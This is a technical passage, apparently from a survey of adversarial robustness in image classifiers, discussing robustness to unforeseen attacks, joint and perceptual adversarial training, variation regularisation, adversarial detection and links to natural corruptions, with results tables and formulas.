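All of these tests assume that the attack leaves the image's true class unchanged, and Kang and colleagues make this part of their definition of an unforeseen attack. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when a change has altered the true class. Inputs that exploit this failure are called invariance-based adversarial examples. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues linked the failure to adversarial training in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

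A network that is perfectly robust at an image x gives the same answer for every image within the budget around x. If one of those images belongs to another class, the network must get it wrong. For example, filling in 10 pixels to close the loop at the top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9. A network that is robust to every 10-pixel change will still classify it as a 4.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can be both accurate and robust at that budget, because it would have to give the grey image every label at once. At smaller budgets, whether a classifier can be both depends on how close the classes lie in the chosen norm, which is why Galloway's group called ε arbitrary.

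mUAR and UA2 do not measure this type of error, because the attacks behind both scores are designed to preserve the class. Testing for it requires altered images that people have relabelled, like the 100 digits on which Galloway's group compared weight decay with batch normalisation. Excessive invariance is probably not why mUAR fell at L∞ ε = 32, since changes of up to an eighth of the brightness range would seldom turn a photograph of one object into a photograph of another. For simple images such as digits, where a few strokes separate the classes, excessive invariance is a more serious limit on how large a budget a defender should train on.

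### Does robustness to the training attack predict the rest?

Many models are needed to tell whether improving robustness to the training attack generally improves robustness to others. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 706 adversarially trained models, including 187 from public collections and published work. Most were CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ at 8/255, CIFAR-10 models trained on L2 at 0.5, or ImageNet models trained on L∞ at 4/255.

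They tested each model with six attacks that differ from the usual training attack. Two are norm attacks, one with a larger budget in the training norm and one in the other norm. StAdv warps the image and ReColor shifts its colours. PPGD and LPA limit the perceptual distance between the original and altered images, which is measured by comparing another neural network's responses to them.

Accuracy was lower under the six attacks than under the training attack, by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, 42 for the CIFAR-10 L2 models and 22 for the ImageNet models. The L2 models lost the most, contrary to what the ImageNet-UA results would suggest. A likely reason is their small budget, since an L2 ball of radius 0.5 covers L∞ changes only up to 2.3/255 and the unseen L∞ attack used 8/255.

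For each unseen attack, Li, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy from its accuracy under the training attack. They report R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When both attacks were norm attacks, R² was above 0.7 in every group. For LPA and StAdv it was close to zero among the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, so how well one of these models resists L∞ attacks is almost no help in predicting how well it resists warps. Of the four attacks without a norm budget, ReColor was the only one for which accuracy under the training attack was a good predictor, perhaps because ReColor also limits how far each colour may move.

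A small network with standard L∞ training shows the same divide. Its accuracy was 49.4% under the training attack and averaged 45.5% under the two unseen norm attacks, but only 19.1% under the other four attacks. Training on one of those four also gave little protection against the standard L∞ attack, under which accuracy was 0.1% for a network trained on StAdv warps and 8.5% for one trained on ReColor. Kang and colleagues found more transfer from warps to L∞, but their score includes attacks with budgets as small as 1/255, whereas this test used 8/255.

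Improvements against the training attack therefore bring smaller improvements against other attacks. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to its training attack scored 70.7% against it, 27 points above a small, quickly trained model at 43.3%. On the six unseen attacks, its lead was only 11 points, at 35.8% to 24.8%. Extrapolating the fitted lines to perfect robustness against the training attack gives an average of 52% on the unseen attacks for both L∞ groups and 35% for the CIFAR-10 L2 group.

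These ceilings are rough because they extend a line far beyond any existing model and include attacks for which the relation is weak. Individual models can also fall far from the line. Two networks with similar accuracy under the training attack, 52.6% and 53.8%, had 26.5% and 46.2% accuracy under the unseen attacks. The second network's training method was not designed for these attacks, so its result needs the usual checks for gradient masking. If the result is correct, 46.2% is already close to the predicted ceiling for a perfect model.

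### How architecture changes the result

Part of the spread between models comes from their design. Singh and colleagues took networks trained only on L∞ attacks at 4/255 and tested them with L2 changes up to 2 and L1 changes up to 75. The L∞ box contains almost none of these changes, by the geometry above. For example, an L1 change of 75 can switch 75 values from one end of their range to the other.

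Two of the networks they tested, both trained by other researchers, would have ranked close together on a leaderboard for L∞ robustness but differed widely under L2 and L1 attacks. The ResNet-50 had 35.5% accuracy under L∞, 18.2% under L2 and 3.9% under L1. The small vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 36.6%, 41.4% and 21.8%, respectively.

Singh and colleagues then traced much of the difference in their own networks to the first layers, called the stem. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, 16 pixels wide in a ViT and 4 in a ConvNeXt, and converts each into a list of numbers. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution in several steps, using small filters that overlap. It adds few parameters and little computation. The following results are for small networks after 50 epochs of L∞ training from scratch, with all figures in per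 cent:

| Network and stem | Clean | L∞ (trained) | L2 (unseen) | L1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, patch | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt, patch | 60.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt, convolutional | 62.1 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT, patch | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT, convolutional | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |

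The isotropic ConvNeXt keeps one resolution throughout, like a ViT, but uses convolutions. Changing its stem added less than 2 points against the training attack and about 19 against each unseen attack. The ordinary ConvNeXt gained half a point against L∞ and about 11 against L2. The advantage remained with longer training and better starting weights. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

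The training recipe can also improve robustness to the training attack while reducing robustness to unseen attacks. Adding heavy data augmentation to the training of a ConvNeXt with a patch stem raised accuracy under L∞ from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered accuracy under L2 from 42.4% to 38.1%. With a convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved accuracy under all three norms. Because L∞ accuracy rose in both cases, tuning the recipe on L∞ alone would not have revealed the loss under L2.

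The best architecture also depended on the attack among their largest networks. After 250 epochs of training with convolutional stems, the ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT under L∞ (56.1% to 54.7%), but the ViT was more accurate under L2 (56.3% to 49.1%) and L1 (32.1% to 23.3%). The ViT was more accurate under the unseen L2 attack than under the L∞ attack it was trained on, though the two budgets are not directly comparable.

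Architecture also matters for attacks without a norm budget. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, UA2 after L∞ training at 4/255 was 7.9% for a ResNet-50, 22.3% for a ConvNeXt and 25.8% for a ViT. The ConvNeXt and ViT are larger than the ResNet-50, and an undefended ConvNeXt of about the same size as the trained one already scored 9.7%. Training added about 13 points to the ConvNeXt's score and 6 to the ResNet-50's.

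Increasing model size alone is less useful. In *OODRobustBench*, larger models did better on unseen attacks, but they fell further below the fitted line because their accuracy under the training attack rose much faster. Among the architectures tested, vision transformers were furthest above the line.

### A geometric explanation from 2026

None of this explains why a network is vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a cause that does not depend on the type of attack. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To estimate the manifold's dimension, they start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network is confident, and measure how many directions the resulting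 images vary in.

The region of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, such as cats, has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, photographs of one class vary in only about 10. Most of the images the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to a person. If the cat region extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog must lie close to it, and a small change is enough to move the photograph into it.

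A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. If two points are chosen at random in a unit cube with D dimensions, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so their squared distance averages D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions. A region that extends far enough in d dimensions can match a random point in those d coordinates, which leaves a squared distance of about (D − d)/6. This is about 500 for a region of a few dimensions and 2 for a region of 3,060. The squared distance is larger if the region's size is limited, and the full calculation by Salvatore and colleagues gives about 50 for a region that extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

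They checked the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracies under L∞ attacks at 8/255 ranged from 0% to about 70% or more. More robust networks had class regions that were lower-dimensional and further from random images. Even in the most robust networks, these regions had about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as photographs have. In a few of those networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the generated images began to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

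If high dimension is the cause, reducing it should help against many attacks at once, because a region that fills image space is close to every image by any measure of distance. There is some evidence for this, since Euclidean distances from random images grew with robustness to L∞ attacks. But the experiments did not measure accuracy under any unseen attack. *OODRobustBench* also found almost no relation between L∞ robustness and StAdv robustness, so it is doubtful that one number per network could account for both. A class region could shrink in most directions and still extend along the few that correspond to warping.

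The 90% threshold may also bias the comparison. Ordinary networks often assign more than 95% probability to the correct class of a photograph, whereas robust ones assign 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects typical inputs for an ordinary network but unusually confident ones for a robust network. This alone could make the robust network's regions look smaller. Measuring these 18 networks under warps and colour changes, with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence, would test the explanation more directly.

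## Training methods meant to cover unseen attacks

A network trained on one attack only partly resists unfamiliar ones, so researchers have tried to broaden the training. The most direct way is to train on several attacks at once.

### Joint adversarial training

Two of the researchers behind the ad-blocker attacks, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two loss functions for this. Suppose the attacks search n different sets of changes, S₁ to Sₙ. Training with the "max" loss attacks each image in all n ways and keeps only the version with the highest loss:

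min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over k of max over δ ∈ Sₖ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The "average" loss keeps all the versions:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ (1/n) · Σₖ max over δ ∈ Sₖ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The max loss suits a defender who cares about worst-case accuracy, because it assumes the attacker picks the most harmful attack for each image. Both losses require running a separate attack for every attack type, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of types.

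Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes of up to about 7.8. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with the worst case taken over both attacks:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average loss | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max loss | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

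Joint training improved the worst case by 8 points over the better of the two specialists. A network that matched each specialist on its own attack could have reached 66.2% if both attacks fooled it on the same images. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised examples because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

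Training on two types of attack may not protect a network against an attacker who mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by part of the allowed amount, then used the remainder for L∞ changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both types had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type per image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for linear classifiers, mixing two norm attacks is no more effective than choosing one.

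### A model in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

To find out why the attacks compete, Tramèr and Boneh analysed a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

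A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sum of all of them can be very informative. If d is 3,072 and α is 2, then η is 0.036, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label 51% of the time, compared with 98% for the sign of the sum.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.072 in this example, can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that all of them point to the wrong class, but it barely affects x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can hardly change the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 111 away from zero. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the second.

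Their theorem rules out a classifier that resists both. With these budgets, the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2 for every classifier, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof compares two attacked examples:

1. An example with label +1, after the L∞ attack, has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
2. An example with label −1, after the L1 attack, also has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.

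The two have the same distribution, so a classifier answers +1 equally often for both, which is right for the first example and wrong for the second. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1. Other attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total.

The result assumes that each budget is large enough to reverse one kind of feature completely and that no feature resists both attackers. The trade-off is evidently less severe for photographs, since the max-loss network in the CIFAR-10 experiment had accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5%, which add up to 128%. Tramèr and Boneh call such distributions much simpler than real data. They also proved a weaker version for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, in which the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that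 shrinks as the number of possible positions grows.

### Gradient masking and better joint attacks

Joint training on MNIST performed poorly for a different reason. After training on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, the best network had a worst-case accuracy of only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to filters they had found in an L∞-trained network, which respond only when a pixel exceeds 0.3, the L∞ budget. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, so an L∞ attack cannot activate these filters there. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the filters contribute no gradient below it, so PGD cannot identify which pixels to change. The L∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but 14.0% under the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predictions. Joint training with PGD produced the same kind of filters because masking the gradient also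 lowers the training loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) merges the separate attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 update from the current point, projects each result onto the ball for its norm, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The max loss, by contrast, compares the attacks only after each has finished.

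On CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.03 (L∞), 0.5 (L2) and 12 (L1), MSD had a worst-case accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the average loss and 34.9% for the max loss. The advantage was smaller on Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 test, which used two norms and lower budgets. There, MSD reached 63.2% and the max loss 61.1%. MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over settings on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs had a worst-case accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the max-loss runs exceeded even 40%.

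The same experiments show that a network can fail against an unseen attack even when the perturbations stay within the budget used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 PGD had 69.1% accuracy under L1 PGD but 8.4% under the pointwise attack, which needs no gradients, with perturbations limited to the same L1 ball.

### Joint training on held-out attacks

Most of these scores are for attack types that the training included. Kang and colleagues tested whether joint training also helps against types that it left out. They trained ResNet-50 networks jointly on L∞ and L2 attacks using the max loss, which took twice the compute of L2 training. The best mUAR rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, and clean accuracy was 68.4% instead of 76.8%.

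The jointly trained network with the best score used an L2 size of 4,800 and an L∞ size of 16. An L2 ball of that size already contains every L∞ change of up to 12, so the L∞ attack probably added little. Other pairs did worse. Training on L∞ and L1 together gave poorer results than training on L1 alone at the same size, and training on L∞ and Elastic warps never matched the score of training on moderate warps alone.

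Maini and colleagues ran a small test in which they trained on MNIST using MSD without the L2 steps. Accuracy under L2 PGD was about 2 points lower than when training included L2. This is weak evidence because they report only PGD results for this test, and PGD had already proved unreliable on MNIST networks.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, give a reason to expect training on L1 and L∞ to cover L2 as well. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so if neither the L1 ball nor the L∞ box around an image crosses it, no line segment between them does either. The classifier is then robust on their convex hull, the smallest set that contains both shapes and every line segment between them.

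The hull makes a large difference to the guarantee. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the two sets has a radius of about 0.22. To calculate the largest one that fits inside the hull, divide the L1 budget by the L∞ budget, which gives 382.5, and call its fractional part α, here 0.5. The radius is then

12 / √(382.5 − α + α²) ≈ 0.61

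This is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but many consist of linear pieces, and Croce and Hein conjecture that the result holds approximately for them.

Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), alternates between L1 and L∞ attacks and never uses L2. They took a small CIFAR-10 network already trained on L∞ and trained it for three more epochs with E-AT or with one of the older methods. Accuracies are in per cent:

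| Extra training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Worst case | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Average loss | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max loss | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

E-AT matched the L2 accuracy of methods that trained on L2 attacks, with about a third of the computation that the max loss needs. The starting network already had 59.8% accuracy under L2, so the extra training accounts for only part of that accuracy. But the result is good evidence that a defence can do as well against an attack it never trained on as defences that did train on it. This evidence does not extend to warps, fog and stickers, because the result depends on L2 lying between the two norms used in training, and those changes do not lie between any two norms.

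### Updating a defence after a new attack appears

The same experiment shows how quickly a defender can respond to a new attack. Three epochs of E-AT, which took about eight minutes, raised the starting network's accuracy under L1 attacks from 7.7% to 48.7% and lowered its accuracy under L∞ attacks by about 4 points. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein needed only one epoch to give a network robust to a single norm some robustness to all three. In the same number of epochs, they also turned networks robust to one norm into networks robust to another, and the resulting networks set new records for L1 robustness on both datasets.

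Fast updates shorten the time during which a new attack works, but they don't prevent its first use. The defender also has to identify the new attack and write a version of it that can run thousands of times during training. Adding an L1 attack is easy because researchers have already worked out how to search an L1 ball. An ad-blocker developer who finds one altered ad in the field has much less information to work with.

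### Perceptual adversarial training

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained on an approximation of every change too small for a person to notice, instead of adding more attacks to the list. Norms are a poor measure of what people notice, because a slight warp or blur can change many pixels a lot and still be hard to see.

Their measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two images. It is calculated as follows:

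1. Pass the image through a convolutional network and record the outputs of its layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the outputs so that their Euclidean length is one.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long list, φ(x).

The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

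d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

In a study with paid online participants, this distance agreed well with people's judgements of how visible seven types of attack were.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) works like ordinary adversarial training, but the budget ε limits d instead of a norm of the pixel changes. The search is harder, because no simple formula projects an image back onto the allowed set. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack therefore adds a penalty for exceeding the budget. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

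(classification loss at x′) − μ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. The attack adjusts μ until it finds a harmful image that stays within the budget. PAT uses a faster version of the attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training (PAT) on ImageNet-100 with five attacks it had not trained on: L∞, L2, JPEG, warps and colour shifts. Worst-case accuracy over all five was 32.5% for PAT, 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. This gain is much larger than any that Kang and colleagues obtained from joint training, though the two studies used different tests.

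*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) disputes that the five attacks were really unseen, because the perceptual attack is the strongest of those tested and can produce many of the same image changes as the others. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since nearly all images vulnerable to L2 attacks or warps were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. If so, PAT succeeds for the same reason that training on a large L2 ball protects against small L∞ changes. This is still useful to a defender, because training on one attack protects against several that look quite different. But it gives no reason to expect protection outside the perceptual budget, for instance against a visible sticker or heavy snow.

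Classifiers also remain vulnerable to attacks within the perceptual budget. On ImageNet-100, the strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy with changes that people did not notice.

### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues looked for a condition under which robustness to a training attack S generalises to a stronger attack T. They count T as unforeseen only if it allows every change that S allows and more. This definition is narrower than usual, but their main argument requires only that both attacks allow the image to be left unchanged.

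They split a network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. If N(x) is the set of images an attack can produce from x, the variation of h under that attack is

V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Variation is thus the greatest distance between the features of any two attacked versions of an image, averaged over images. The theorem uses it to limit how much the loss can rise from the training attack to the new one:

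L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses of the whole network f under the two attacks. The constant σ limits how much the class scores can change per unit of distance between features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the scores.

To prove the bound, let x* be the highest-loss image that T can produce from x. The worst loss under S is at least the loss at x, because S always allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged. The gap for x is therefore at most the loss at x* minus the loss at x. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between the features of x* and x, and this distance cannot exceed the maximum in the definition of variation. Averaging over images gives the bound.

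A defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which gives an upper limit on the variation under T for any given variation under S. If such a function exists, reducing variation under the training attack also lowers the limit on the gap. Variation regularisation adds this quantity to the training loss, with a weight γ:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) + γ · max over x₁, x₂ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

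The second term requires another search, for two altered versions of the image whose features lie as far apart as possible.

Dai and colleagues report better robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Adding the penalty to PAT improved accuracy by 21% on attacks that use the LPIPS distance. Those attacks resemble the ones PAT trains on, so the gain is weak evidence of robustness to new types. The combination also had the best accuracy reported at the time on a set of L∞, L2, warp and colour-shift attacks.

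The theory's weak point is the expansion function. For two budgets in the same norm, it seems reasonable that features stable under the smaller one would change only moderately under the larger. This is much less certain for L∞ changes and warps, since *OODRobustBench* found that robustness to one barely predicted robustness to the other. The bound also concerns only the gap. A network whose features never change has zero variation and no gap, but it gives every image the same answer, and too large a γ would push a network in that direction.

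### Augmentation and pretraining

Some methods improve robustness to unseen attacks without generating any attacks during training. Kang and colleagues compared several, using networks trained on all of ImageNet and tested on the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy is in per cent, and the other columns are UAR scores:

| Network | Clean | mUAR | Fog | Elastic | Snow | L1 | Gabor | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
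| ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 24.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 95.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, large-scale pretraining | 97.1 | 19.0 | 26.2 | 29.4 | 20.3 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 1.9 |

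Stylized ImageNet repaints the training photographs in other visual styles, so that networks rely less on texture. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to small parts of the image. AugMix, which mixes random alterations, had the largest effect and also raised clean accuracy. It improved the score on Fog, the one attack against which L2 training had not helped much, but made no difference against JPEG. Pretraining on about a billion images, roughly a thousand times as many as in ImageNet, raised the mUAR of a ResNeXt-101 by less than 6 points.

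Mild adversarial training improved robustness more than any of these methods. Using L2 attacks of size only 150, Kang and colleagues raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 14.0 to 27.1, while clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.6%. Those networks were trained only on ImageNet-100, so the absolute scores are not strictly comparable, but the increase was 13 points, compared with 10 for AugMix. Avoiding a loss of clean accuracy, the usual argument for augmentation, is therefore a weak reason to prefer it at this level of protection.

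The gain from AugMix also seems to depend on the attacks being small. UAR gives small attacks the most weight, but on UA2, which uses medium-sized attacks, AugMix improved a ResNet-50 by only about 2 points.

The pretrained model DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, scored slightly higher on UA2 than an L∞-trained vision transformer (27.7% to 25.8%). DINOv2 showed signs of gradient masking, so a fair comparison would need stronger versions of the eight core attacks.

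### Detecting attacked images

A detector flags attacked images so that the system can reject them, rather than trying to classify them correctly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares two representations of each image. The first is the image's features inside an ordinary network, where an attack moves the image away from others of its true class. The second rounds every pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. A value of 0.38, scaled to 38, becomes either 37 or 41. This rounding scatters the images, so a small attack changes an image's neighbours less in the second representation than in the first. The detector measures the mismatch between the two representations in six ways, and a standard classifier uses the six numbers to decide whether to flag the image.

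On CIFAR-10 it was right more than 95% of the time for twelve of thirteen attacks, including patches, rotations and AutoAttack. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%, because blur distorts both representations in similar ways.

Kaul and colleagues also adapted attacks to their detector, trying to fool the classifier while keeping the two representations consistent. The detection rate fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets. The attacker knew the design but not the secret bits. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier on a company's own server, but not for an ad blocker, because advertisers can download its code, which would include the bits. Even on a server, an attacker who can submit many altered images needs only one to get through.

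## What adversarial training does for natural corruptions

Fog, sensor noise and compression do not adapt to a classifier, so average accuracy under random damage is the relevant measure of robustness to them. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the most harmful small change to each image. It can only help with corruptions if errors under large random changes are related to errors under small optimised ones.

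### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that a network which makes mistakes under random noise should also have adversarial examples close to the original images. Their calculation starts with a flat decision boundary at distance r from an image. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the image's d values. Only the component of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across it, and this component also has standard deviation σ, whatever the value of d. The probability of an error is therefore

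p = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose inputs have d = 3,072 dimensions, gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, or 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than that distance, so the large gap between random and optimised changes comes from the number of dimensions.

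The distance to the boundary grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.31. For the boundary to lie beyond the common L2 budget of 0.5, the error rate under this noise would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, and its boundary was further away than the formula predicts.

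The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape, but it bounds the distance to an error from the noisy images instead of the clean one. If a classifier has an error rate p below one half under the noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). A network with no adversarial examples near its noisy images must therefore be accurate under noise. A network that is accurate under noise could still have adversarial examples nearby, because a thin region of errors could pass close to every image and contain almost none of the noisy images.

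Training on noise gives some protection against attacks. On a controlled visual task, *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found 90% fewer adversarial errors when the attack was confined to the manifold, the set of images the task could produce. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Noise training helped much less on ImageNet. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) attacked ResNet-50 networks with a very small L∞ budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. Accuracy under attack was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% after training with Gaussian noise and 58.5% after adversarial training.

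Ford and colleagues also used noise as a quick check for gradient masking. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

The formula fails for an L∞-trained digit classifier. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and under pepper noise it was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network thresholding its input. The decision boundary of a network that does this is far from flat. Tramèr and Boneh found filters that respond only above the L∞ budget in another network that thresholds its input.

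The argument doesn't apply to fog or contrast changes. Fog adds a smooth bright layer, and lower contrast pulls all pixel values towards their average. Each moves an image in a particular direction, and the share of random directions that lead to errors is weak evidence of whether that direction does.

### The frequency account

A second account does cover fog and contrast. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves (high frequencies) make up the fine detail. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail. The network should then do better under noise and blur, which mostly disturb fine detail, and worse under fog and low contrast, which mostly disturb the slow waves.

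To place each corruption C on this scale, they measured the change it makes to an image X and passed that change through a filter H that removes the slow waves. The high-frequency share is the fraction of the squared L2 length that remains:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

They then tested the networks in three ways. In the first test, they added a single wave pattern with an L2 length of 4 to CIFAR-10 images and repeated this for each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. In the second test, they filtered random noise to a chosen frequency band and rescaled it to a length of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

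The third test is the most direct, because it changes the use of fine detail without any attacks. Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of an ordinary network, either a low-pass filter that removes fast waves or a high-pass filter that removes slow ones. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
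| Ordinary | 96.3 | 77.3 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 69.2 |
| High-pass filter | 93.8 | 67.5 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 88.1 | 78.1 |

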